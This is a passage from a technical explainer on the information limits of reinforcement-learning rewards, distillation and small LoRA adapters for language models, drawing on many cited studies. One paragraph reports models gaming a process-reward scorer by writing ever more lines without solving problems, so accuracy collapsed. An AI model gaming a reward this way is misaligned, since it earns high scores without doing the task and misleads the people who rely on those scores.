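Finer grades help only a little, because the ceiling rises with the logarithm of the number of possible scores. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes training for models that use software tools, with a reward of 1.0 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Having three possible scores instead of two raises the ceiling from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. The training program also stops an episode and gives a negative reward as soon as the model formats a tool call incorrectly. Like R1-Zero's format score, this penalty doesn't raise the ceiling.

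Written feedback can contain much more information than a number. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of two candidate drug molecules with rewards of 5.037 and 4.236. The numbers rank the molecules, but a short table of their properties shows that the first one binds weakly because it lacks a basic amine group. The lab's method passes such comments to a language model, which edits the molecule. It needed 3.8 times fewer simulated binding tests than a specialised reinforcement-learning method. But the method improves the text that the model edits, not the model's weights, so it avoids the limit on rewards without adding information to the model.

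Process rewards can put more information into the weights than a single reward for the whole attempt. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises an argument by Yingru Li that scoring each step separately raises the ceiling from the entropy of a single number to the entropy of the whole series of rewards. An attempt with 20 steps, each marked right or wrong, could then supply up to 20 bits. These bits come from the human expert or model that marks the steps. If a model marks them, the bits come from its weights and ultimately from the data that trained it, and they may include the model's mistakes.

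Ordinary text can also supply information. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) let a model write out reasoning before it predicts the next token of a document. The reward is how much the reasoning raises the log-probability of the actual token over a prediction made without it, so the information comes from the document and no checker is needed. They used the method near the end of pretraining, on one random token per document. A small Qwen model's average over a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary pretraining on the same text raised it to 30.9%.

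### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation provides one score per token. The model being trained, called the student, writes an attempt, and a second model, the teacher, reads it and computes the probability it would have given to each token. The reward for token $\hat y_t$ is

$$r_t=\log p_{\text{teacher}}(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1})-\log p_{\text{student}}(\hat y_t\mid \hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{t-1}).$$

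The reward is negative when the student picks a token to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student did. Averaged over the student's attempts, the reward is highest when the two models give the same probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher heavily penalized the tokens that began each misguided phrase, but not the wrong final answer, because it followed from the earlier text.

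To compare the two methods, the lab first trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on a set of mathematics problems, then distilled the resulting model back into the same base model. The student reached the teacher's score on AIME problems in under 10 training steps, where reinforcement learning had taken 70. The lab estimates that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computing power. Computing power fell more than the number of steps because the attempts were shorter and each step used fewer of them. The lab attributes the speed-up to the model getting more information from each attempt, on the order of $N$ bits for an attempt of $N$ tokens, compared with about one bit in reinforcement learning.

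This can't be right as a total. The teacher differs from the base model only because of its own reinforcement learning, so everything it had learned about the answer key came through pass-or-fail scores. By the replay argument,

$$I(\theta_{\text{student}};K\mid Z)\;\le\;I(\theta_{\text{teacher}};K\mid Z)\;\le\;H(\text{the teacher's rewards}\mid Z).$$

The student therefore received no more information about the answers than the teacher had, however many tokens the teacher scored. Distillation only delivered that information faster. The lab suggests that reinforcement learning spends most of its compute searching for strategies, and that passing on a strategy takes little once a model has found it. The saving also leaves out the compute for the 70 steps of reinforcement learning needed to produce the teacher.

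Another of the lab's experiments supports the view that the information came from the teacher. The lab repeated the distillation with a single problem, the evaluation of a limit, using 256 attempts in each of 20 steps. The student again came close to the teacher's AIME score. The problem is one line of mathematics and holds perhaps a few dozen bits, so the prompt could not have supplied the improvement.

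A teacher from a different training process can supply more information. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that reinforcement learning raised an already fine-tuned model from 55.0% to 67.6% on AIME 2024 in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same starting model to 74.4% in 1,800. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab's replication of this recipe as independent confirmation that dense scores on a model's own attempts are efficient. The student could draw on everything the teacher had learned in its own pretraining and post-training, so the number of rewards no longer limits how much information the student can gain.

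### Do denser rewards need larger adapters?

If denser rewards put more information into the weights, a small adapter should eventually run out of capacity. Thinking Machines Lab trained a rank-32 adapter on about 400,000 worked answers, and it ended up 13% behind full fine-tuning. After on-policy distillation, which scores every token, the gap was only 6%. So the gap was larger with the worked answers, which were the larger dataset, and scoring every token did not widen it.

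In a student project for a Stanford course, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Mark Gernitis tested whether denser rewards require a higher LoRA rank. Gernitis trained the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3-1.7B-Base on competition mathematics with outcome rewards, process rewards and distillation. Each kind of reward was tested with five adapter ranks from 1 to 256 and with full fine-tuning, three times per setting, for 54 runs in all. Accuracy was 37.5% before training. With outcome rewards, it reached 55.0% at rank 1 and 55.3% with full fine-tuning. With distillation, it reached 42.7% at rank 1 and 42.0% with full fine-tuning. With process rewards, it peaked at 46.7% at rank 1 and 48.3% with full fine-tuning.

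Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the idea that information content determines how large an adapter must be. That is too strong, because the runs were short, with 100 steps of 16 attempts each. An outcome reward could therefore supply at most 1,600 bits. Distillation scored at most about 2.5 million tokens, and the real information was probably far below one bit per token, because a student and a competent teacher agree on most tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million numbers, which can store about two million bits at 2 bits each. It probably had enough capacity in all three cases, so we would expect the same result whether or not information content determines the required adapter size. The test set of 100 problems would also have hidden small differences.

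For the process rewards, a separate model scored each line of an attempt for how likely it was to be on a correct path, without seeing the answer key, and training added up the scores of all later lines. The students began to write more and more lines until they hit the length limit without giving an answer. Accuracy fell to about zero in most runs by step 80, at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The line-by-line scores provided more bits per attempt than a pass-or-fail mark, but those bits reflected how plausible the scoring model rated each line, and a student could get high scores without solving the problem.

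## How does the base model's pass rate limit what rewards can teach?

Ben learns little from Ana's digits if he can predict them. The amount of information in a run of scores therefore depends on the pass rate, the probability that an attempt succeeds.

### Average bits and the bits in one success

For a pass rate of *p*, the entropy of a pass-or-fail score, called the binary entropy, is

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

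| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0.000001 | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

The average information from a pass/fail reward is highest when the model passes half its attempts and falls on either side, so a model that passes 99 times in 100 gets only 0.081 bits per attempt, the same as one that passes once in 100.

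The limit of one bit per episode applies to the average, so a single success can carry more. At a pass rate of one in a million, it carries about 20 bits. Ana could leave out the zeros and just tell Ben that the first attempt to pass was number 734,912. Naming one attempt out of a million takes about 20 bits, and Ben, whose computer has written the same attempts, then knows which solution was right. But a success takes a million attempts on average, so that comes to about 0.00002 bits per attempt. A low pass rate is a problem mainly because of the computing power that goes into the failures.

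### Patel's argument

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Karpathy, compared this curve with supervised training, where the model sees the right answer and gains log₂(1/*p*) bits. Supervised training gives more bits when the pass rate is below one half, and reinforcement learning gives more above it. Patel considers a plot of pass rates from 0 to 1 misleading because it makes the two methods look evenly matched. Scaling laws suggest that raising a pass rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing power as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the plot gives each tenfold increase the same width, reinforcement learning is competitive only in a thin strip at the end, where the model is already good. A low pass rate also makes training erratic, since most batches contain no success and an occasional one moves the weights a long way.

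The curve helps explain why people train models with self-play and curricula. In self-play, a program's opponent is about as strong as the program, so the program wins about half its games and each result carries nearly a full bit. A curriculum starts with easy tasks and moves to harder ones as the model improves, which keeps the pass rate away from zero.

Patel also argues that if a base model almost never solves a kind of problem, the scores contain almost no information and reinforcement learning cannot get started. So he is not surprised that researchers see it only eliciting abilities the model already had from pretraining. He does count AlphaGo's Move 37, which startled professional players in its match against Lee Sedol, as a new strategy taught by reinforcement learning. But he notes that AlphaGo had self-play and a great deal of computing power for its time.

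A model can't learn from successes it never has. But its pass rate at the start of training doesn't determine how high that rate can go, because every update changes it, and learning easy tasks can raise it on hard ones.

A score on one task can also be informative about others. *Leveraged Learning* (Chernowitz, 2026) gives an example in which a learner has to discover a rule that turns each of the inputs 0 and 1 into a 0 or a 1. There are four such rules, so a learner who knows nothing else needs two answers, each worth one bit. A learner who already knows that the two outputs differ needs only one answer to determine both, because if 0 becomes 1, then 1 must become 0. Similarly, if a hundred competition problems all depend on whether the model checks special cases, training on scores from a few of them may raise the pass rate on all of them.

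### A solution in twenty steps

Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It gets all 20 right once in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, attempts. If only the outcome is rewarded, a sample of 1,000 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of including a success.

Suppose a checker marks each step as the model writes it, and the model retries each step until it is right. Each step takes two tries on average, so the whole solution takes about 40 tries. This process reward needs a checker that can judge an unfinished solution.

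A curriculum can achieve something similar with outcome rewards alone. On problems that need only five of these steps, the model passes once in 32 attempts, and each score carries 0.2 bits on average. If training on these problems raises the accuracy of each step from 50% to 90%, the model will solve the 20-step problems about once in eight attempts, even if it has never been rewarded for solving one. This works only if the long problems are made of the same steps as the short ones.

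### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, proved theorems about this contrast between outcome and process rewards for a simplified language model. In this model, a fixed function $\phi$ turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a list of numbers for each candidate next token, and training adjusts only a weight vector $w$ that converts those numbers into probabilities. Every response has *N* tokens, each with *k* options, and every prompt has exactly one correct response.

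They also assume that some weight vector of length 1 scores the correct next token above every wrong one, by a margin of at least $\gamma$, whenever the preceding tokens are correct. A good solution therefore exists, and the only difficulty is finding it. The outcome reward is 1 if the entire response matches the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training follows the policy gradient with this reward as the advantage, so a failed attempt leaves the weights unchanged.

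If the base model gives the correct response to a prompt a probability of $\alpha$, a version of this method can raise it to $1-\varepsilon$ with a number of scores of the order of

$$\frac{1/\alpha+1/\varepsilon}{\gamma^2},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The $1/\alpha$ is the number of attempts one expects to make before a success.

Some prompts are much harder for the base model than others, so Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile, $Q(\varepsilon)$. If the base model gives the correct response a probability of 0.001 or less on a tenth of the prompts and a higher one on the rest, then $Q(0.1)=0.001$. Bringing the average error below $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/(Q(\varepsilon)\gamma^2)$ scores. If the base model does no better than picking tokens at random on the hardest prompts, $Q$ is only $k^{-N}$ for responses of $N$ tokens with $k$ options each, and the number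 of scores grows like $k^N$. With two options per token, $k^N$ is about a million for 20 tokens and about 10³⁰ for 100 tokens.

A better algorithm would not help in general, because for any learning method that can sample from the base model and ask for outcome rewards, there is a task on which it needs at least about this many scores. Better pretraining doesn't remove the difficulty either. There is a proof that *n* worked examples can reduce the error to about $1/(\gamma^2 n)$, and that on some tasks no way of pretraining with *n* examples produces a base model with a useful quantile below that error. On those tasks, learning from outcome rewards would need exponentially many attempts to do much better than pretraining alone.

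With process rewards, a checker reports after every token whether the response so far is correct. The number of scores then depends on the chance of getting the next token right, which is $1/k$ even for random picking. Its factor of $k^N$ becomes $Nk$, which for two options and 20 tokens is 40 instead of about a million.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also trained such a model on 32 kinds of synthetic prompts, with 128-token responses and 32 options per token. On four of the kinds, the base model's chance of a correct response was below 10⁻¹². Training included about four million attempts (4,000 steps of 1,024 each), so one would expect no successes on those four. The model stayed at zero on them with outcome rewards but improved with process rewards.

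Their evidence from a real language model is weaker. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 competition problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from the post-trained Qwen3-8B. The post-trained model did better across most of the difficulty range, but both had an estimated pass rate of zero on the hardest problems. A model with a true pass rate of 1% on each problem would fail all 64 attempts on more than half of them, so zero successes in 64 could reflect either a barrier or a moderately low pass rate.

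The theorem is also less restrictive for real training than its name suggests. In its setting only one exact string passes, whereas a mathematics problem usually has a huge number of acceptable solutions. Its lower bound describes the worst case. When easy and hard prompts share steps, as in the 20-step example, learning the easy ones can raise the probability of success on the hard ones, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

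### A good method that competes with guessing

A model's pass rate does not always reflect how often it uses the right method. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a parity puzzle. The model sees a row of numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to give their product. In a fraction *q* of the training examples, the answer follows a long calculation that multiplies in one number at a time. The rest give only the answer. Neural networks learn the long method easily, but learning to give the product of 50 numbers in one step is believed to require exponentially many examples.

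After pretraining, the model wrote out the long calculation in a fraction *q* of its answers and guessed in the others, so its accuracy was (1+*q*)/2, or 62.5% for *q* = 0.25. When it had to pick the most probable token at every position and *q* was below 1/3, it always gave the short answer and was right only half the time, even after nearly 13 million training examples.

The researchers then had the model generate answers and trained it on those that were right. A long calculation always passes and a guess passes half the time, so each round doubles the odds of the long method relative to guessing:

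$$\frac{q_{n+1}}{1-q_{n+1}}=2\,\frac{q_n}{1-q_n}.$$

Starting from 0.25, one round gives 0.4, which is above 1/3. Starting from one in a million, passing 1/3 would take only about 19 rounds, as long as each round has enough attempts for the long method to appear at all. For a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this procedure is efficient unless long examples are exponentially rare in the data.

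The pass rate here was never below one half, so the average score carried nearly a full bit no matter how rare the long method was. Patel's curve would put such a task in the region where rewards are informative. Predicting whether reinforcement learning will find a good method requires knowing not only the pass rate but also how often that method appears and how well competing methods do.

The same experiments support the view that reinforcement learning elicits what pretraining has already taught. On five-digit multiplication, small models that always picked the most probable token went from almost no correct answers to 100% after reinforcement learning, but the long method was already in their pretraining data. On seven-digit multiplication, with long examples in only a tenth of the data, pretraining failed to teach the long method, and reinforcement learning then failed too.

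### What base models solve in many attempts

If reinforcement learning only makes existing methods more frequent, a base model should solve the same problems when it gets more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If problem *i* has a pass rate of $p_i$ and there are *M* problems, then on average

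$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large *k*, pass@*k* depends on how many problems have a pass rate that isn't negligible. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of its attempts, and reinforcement learning produces a model that solves 60 of them in 95% of attempts and never solves the other 40. Accuracy rises from 2% to 57%, but with 256 attempts per problem the base model would solve about 99 problems and the trained model would solve 60.

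Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, the trained models were ahead at small *k*, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's did not close the gap.

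Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k in mathematics, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school-level word problems, the base model reached the correct answer on 25 of the hardest, and for 24 of these at least one solution was sound. A different method, training on solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, raised the ceiling. The trained model beat its base model at every *k*, which fits the replay argument because those solutions contained information from another model.

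They conclude that current reinforcement learning stays within the limits of the base model. Part of their evidence is that the trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that their tokens were, on average, unsurprising to it. But this test covered only two problems, and an average over tokens can miss a decisive step. A step that the base model takes once in 1,000 attempts adds about 10 bits of surprise, which is only 0.005 extra bits per token in a 2,000-token solution.

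*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 word problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its pass rate on them was already 23.5%, so they were not very hard for it.

Yue and colleagues used models that were small by commercial standards, and they left open whether more training would change their result. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked pass@1024, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 1,024 attempts, while training a model with a trillion weights. Reinforcement learning raised this share at first, but the share then levelled off while accuracy kept climbing.

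Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found a larger effect in a controlled experiment, reported in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model on an artificial language whose rules replace one string with another, for example "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and received only a pass-or-fail score at the end. On the harder problems, applying the rules one by one took more than 256 tokens.

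The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems reliably within 16 attempts. It had begun to combine rules, for example replacing "bae" directly with "a", which the pretraining examples never did. These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training steps and overtook the single rules at around 12,500. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved faster at first but then stalled, because the model also copied the invalid shortcuts in those attempts.

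These results are consistent with the curve. Most of the training problems (60%) were short enough to solve with single rules, so the model could learn from successes on these long before it could solve the hardest ones. The base model's pass rate on the hardest problems was practically zero, but this poorly predicted what the model would learn from rewards on easier problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B, after training to simplify logic circuits, could reach solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Pass rates can't show whether this is a new ability or a recombination of old ones, because that depends on how a new ability is defined.

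### Partial credit from an accurate checker

If a low pass rate is the obstacle, giving near misses more reward than hopeless attempts should overcome it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* with a deliberately simple task, writing a film line that includes "life is like a box of chocolates". When only the complete line earned a reward, Qwen2-7B's pass rate rose from 3.5% to 99.9%, while Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 0.5% to only 10%. They then scored each attempt by how few letters would have to change to match the line. With this dense reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 49%.

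They did the same with one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12*x*² − *xy* − 6*y*² = 0. The expression factors, so the solutions lie on two lines, which contain 51 and 67 pairs. Both lines include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. A second language model gave partial credit for five milestones, the last of which was subtracting the pair counted twice. With a pass-or-fail reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass rate rose from 3.9% to 10%. With partial credit, it reached 92%, and some of the model's solutions differed from the one the researchers had written.

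Clay and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only selects. It is good evidence that a better reward can rescue a run that would otherwise stall. But they tailored the partial credit to a single problem, including a special score of 0.6 for the near miss 118, so the reward contained much of the solution. They also tested the model only on that problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether it became better at others. The 3.9% pass rate wasn't vanishingly small either. It gives about 0.24 bits per attempt, and Qwen2-7B had learned the film line from a slightly lower pass rate.

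Models whose pass rate started at exactly zero stayed at zero, even with dense rewards. Qwen3-8B never produced the film line in 10,000 attempts before training or 10,000 afterwards. The researchers had also trained one copy of the mathematics model to avoid the right answer. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, the reward for reaching all five milestones or for answering 118, but it never gave a correct answer.

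These failures don't contradict the theorem about process rewards. While exploring, the method of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu picks tokens completely at random half the time, and it tries again from the last correct token. Clay and colleagues graded finished attempts sampled from the model alone, so a token the model gave almost no probability would still practically never appear.

In ordinary programming tasks, partial credit seems to matter much less. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared rewarding a program only when it passes all its tests with rewarding it for the share of tests it passes. Partial credit sped up early training and slightly improved final accuracy, but the model did worse at large *k*. Models trained with the two rewards solved nearly the same training tasks, and only 97 were solved under one reward but not the other.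 The models could already solve many of the tasks, so there were fewer stalled runs for partial credit to help.

### Rewards that carry no information

The extreme case is a reward unrelated to the answer. If Ana tosses a coin to grade each attempt, her digits carry no information about the answer key, and Ben could toss his own coin instead. So any improvement must come from the base model, the prompts or the training procedure.

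In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, random coin-toss rewards by 21.4, and even rewarding only wrong answers by 24.1. But random rewards did little for most other models and made some of the Llama and OLMo models worse.

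One proposed explanation for the gains from random rewards is that training reinforces a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it had no way to run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with a sentence announcing that it would use Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

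Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because the training algorithm, GRPO, uses clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so random rewards push an attempt's probability up as often as down, and without clipping these pushes should cancel on average. Once a token's probability has risen past the limit, clipping blocks further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. The reverse happens when the probability has fallen too far, so the pushes no longer cancel. Shao and colleagues found that the net effect made the tokens in the model's own answers more probable, which strengthens what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, they saw no reliable gain in 650 steps.

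Clay and colleagues offer another explanation, that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with 100 mathematics prompts, but with 10,000 varied chat prompts it improved only slightly on MATH and got worse on another competition test. In their view, likely answers collect more random reward because they come up more often, and a narrow set of prompts concentrates this effect on one subject. This overlooks Shao and colleagues' point that, under GRPO, likely answers also collect more random penalties.

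The results for a different model, OLMo 3, also fit badly with the idea that random rewards reinforce whatever a model is likely to write. If that were so, a model that is right 86% of the time on school-level word problems should have improved, but after training on 100 mathematics prompts with random rewards, OLMo 3's accuracy fell from 86% to about 32%. The paper's finding that the damage stayed within mathematics is better supported, since OLMo 3's scores on general knowledge and on following instructions fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 varied prompts, all its scores collapsed.

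*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows more cleanly that prompts matter. It reports training an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless token strings, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two setups produced sharply different outcomes, although neither the strings nor the rewards contained any mathematics.

Memorised test problems may account for some of the gain on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The review also cites work that found gains on models outside the Qwen family and judged the clipping effect too small to explain them. It treats the cause as unsettled.

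The 2025 AIME was the one test in Shao and colleagues' study that the models could not have memorised, because its problems appeared after their training data. Correct rewards clearly did better than the others on this test, where the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

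## How small an adapter can reproduce the gains?

The number of rewards limits how much a model can learn from them, but a gain in accuracy may need far less information than that limit allows. Researchers can estimate how much it needs by restricting which parts of the model can change during training. Suppose they freeze the base model and train an adapter of 1,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits. If the result performs as well as a model whose weights were all trained, then 16,000 bits are enough to reproduce the gain, given the base model and the code that builds the adapter.

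When a small adapter reproduces the gains, its size is an upper limit on the size needed, because an even smaller one might have worked. A failure is harder to interpret, because the adapter may be too small to hold the necessary change, or it may be large enough but training didn't find the right weights.

### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. For supervised fine-tuning, it trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over either Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, or part of OpenThoughts3, a reasoning dataset. The lab tried a range of learning rates for every rank and kept the best, so that a badly chosen rate would not make an adapter look worse.

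High-rank adapters learned at almost the same pace as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, and this happened sooner for smaller adapters. The lab thinks the small adapters ran out of capacity, and a rough calculation supports this. A rank-1 adapter for the eight-billion-weight Llama has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits at 2 bits each. At about 1 bit of loss per token, 12,000 worked answers of 500 tokens contain that much information. However, that is the capacity needed to memorise the answers word for word. The lab notes that learning that carries over to new text needs fewer bits, but leaves open how many.

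In reinforcement learning, small adapters kept up with full fine-tuning. The lab trained the Llama 3.1 base model with eight billion weights on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and rewarded only correct final answers. Every rank, including rank 1, reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. The lab repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a larger and harder set of problems. The learning curves and the results on held-out AIME problems were almost identical at all ranks. With both small adapters and full fine-tuning, the models began to write longer solutions, check their own work and go back to try another approach.

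The lab had predicted this match because the rewards in the MATH run could carry at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has almost ten times as many parameters as that, so the match fits the prediction but shows little about how much smaller the adapter could be.

An adapter's performance also depends on where it is placed. The lab compared adapters on a model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens, with adapters on its MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. An attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million.

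In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026), Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti report findings that seem to contradict the result for small ranks. They used reinforcement learning to train five models of at most 1.5 billion weights, each for less than 24 hours on a single GPU. Rank-8 adapters consistently did badly, while rank-256 adapters helped some models a lot. DeepScaleR-1.5B, for example, rose from 28.9% to 40.0% on AIME 2024. Two models that already specialised in mathematics or reasoning got worse at rank 256 and mostly did not change at rank 8.

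Lack of capacity can't explain why rank 8 failed. One pass through the data, with eight attempts at each of 7,000 problems, gives at most 56,000 bits, and a rank-8 adapter for such a model has millions of parameters. The small adapters more likely learned too slowly for runs of a few hundred steps. Khan and colleagues themselves found that rank 256 changed the randomness of the models' outputs up to three times as much as rank 8. In Gernitis's experiment with a model of similar size, rank 1 kept up with full fine-tuning.

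### An adapter of thirteen numbers

A LoRA adapter needs at least one column and one row for each matrix it adapts, so its minimum size depends on the model's width. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got around this limit with a method they call TinyLoRA.

It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. Each piece measures how far the input points in one direction, multiplies the result by a constant and sends it out in another direction. TinyLoRA keeps only the *r* largest pieces of each frozen matrix $W$, and Morris and colleagues found that two worked best. The input directions of these pieces form a matrix $V$, the output directions form $U$, and the constants form $\Sigma$. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains a small *r*-by-*r* matrix $R$ that recombines the pieces:

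$$W' = W + U\Sigma R V^{\top}.$$

This needs at least one number for each matrix, which can mean several hundred for a large model. TinyLoRA goes further by building $R$ from random matrices that never change:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i.$$

A random seed fixes the matrices $P_i$, and training adjusts only the $v_i$. With a single $v$, training can move $W$ only along one fixed direction, and $v = 0$ gives the base model. Several weight matrices can share the same $v$, so the adapter for a whole model can shrink to one number.

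Someone who has the base model, the code and the seed needs only the values of the adapter's parameters to rebuild the trained model. For 13 parameters at 16 bits each, that is 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, on GSM8K. They report that training a single number raised its accuracy by about 4 points from 76%, while training 13 numbers raised it to 91% and 120 raised it to 95%. The run went through roughly 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so the rewards could carry at most 90,000 bits. The finished 13-number adapter can hold at most 208 bits, about 0.2% of that. Choosing the best of seven learning rates adds at most 2.8 bits.

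The other reward bits may still have been necessary to find the right settings. Someone opening a four-digit lock by trial and error may need thousands of failed attempts to find a code that contains only about 13 bits of information. The limit derived from the rewards applies to all the information the search receives, while the adapter's size measures how much of it the model has to keep.

In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested the models on GSM8K and five harder sets of math problems. The table gives the average accuracy over the six tests and the share of the gain from full fine-tuning that each adapter recovered.

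| Model | Numbers trained | Average accuracy | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7% | |
| | 16 | 37.1% | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0% | 80% |
| | all weights | 48.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3% | |
| | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| | all weights | 55.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 37.2% | |
| | 196 | 43.7% | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8% | 70% |
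| | all weights | 59.5% | 100% |

The larger of the two Instruct models needed fewer numbers, although it has more than twice as many weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B needed many more. With 196 numbers it recovered less than a third of the gain, and its score on MATH-500 fell slightly.

### Why so small an adapter cannot memorise

Spread over 7,500 training problems, 208 bits come to 0.03 bits per problem, so the adapter can't contain a list of answers. Whatever it changes has to help with many problems at once. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this intuition into a guarantee. If the change to the model has a description of $C$ bits and training used $m$ problems, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

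$$\text{accuracy on new problems}\;\ge\;\text{accuracy on training problems}-\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

apart from a small correction that vanishes when one samples many attempts per problem. The new problems must come from the same source as the training problems.

For a 208-bit description, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 10 percentage points. For a 90,000-bit description, the penalty exceeds 100 points, so the formula guarantees nothing. The same is true of an ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter.

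Zhu and colleagues trained the four-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a rank-64 adapter. They then used on-policy distillation to transfer what it had learned to copies of the base model with TinyLoRA adapters, and rounded each trained parameter to one of five values. The copies kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. Judging from the penalties they report, describing each adapter takes several thousand bits. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's measured accuracy.

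Morris and colleagues had tested only mathematics, so the tests in four areas are useful evidence. Zhu and colleagues also conclude that the training gave the model new capabilities. Their formula does not support this, because an ability the base model already had, and that training only made reliable, would carry over to new problems just as well.

### Doubts about the size of the gain

Morris and colleagues give two different GSM8K starting scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In their account of the GSM8K run, the model scores 76% before training, so training 13 parameters adds 15 points. In their comparison across six tests, it rises from 88.2% to 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of less than 4 points, and 76.0% is the score of the smaller 3B model. They took the starting scores and full fine-tuning scores in that comparison from another group's paper. The mismatch may be a mix-up, or the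 two evaluations may have used different prompts or different ways of picking tokens.

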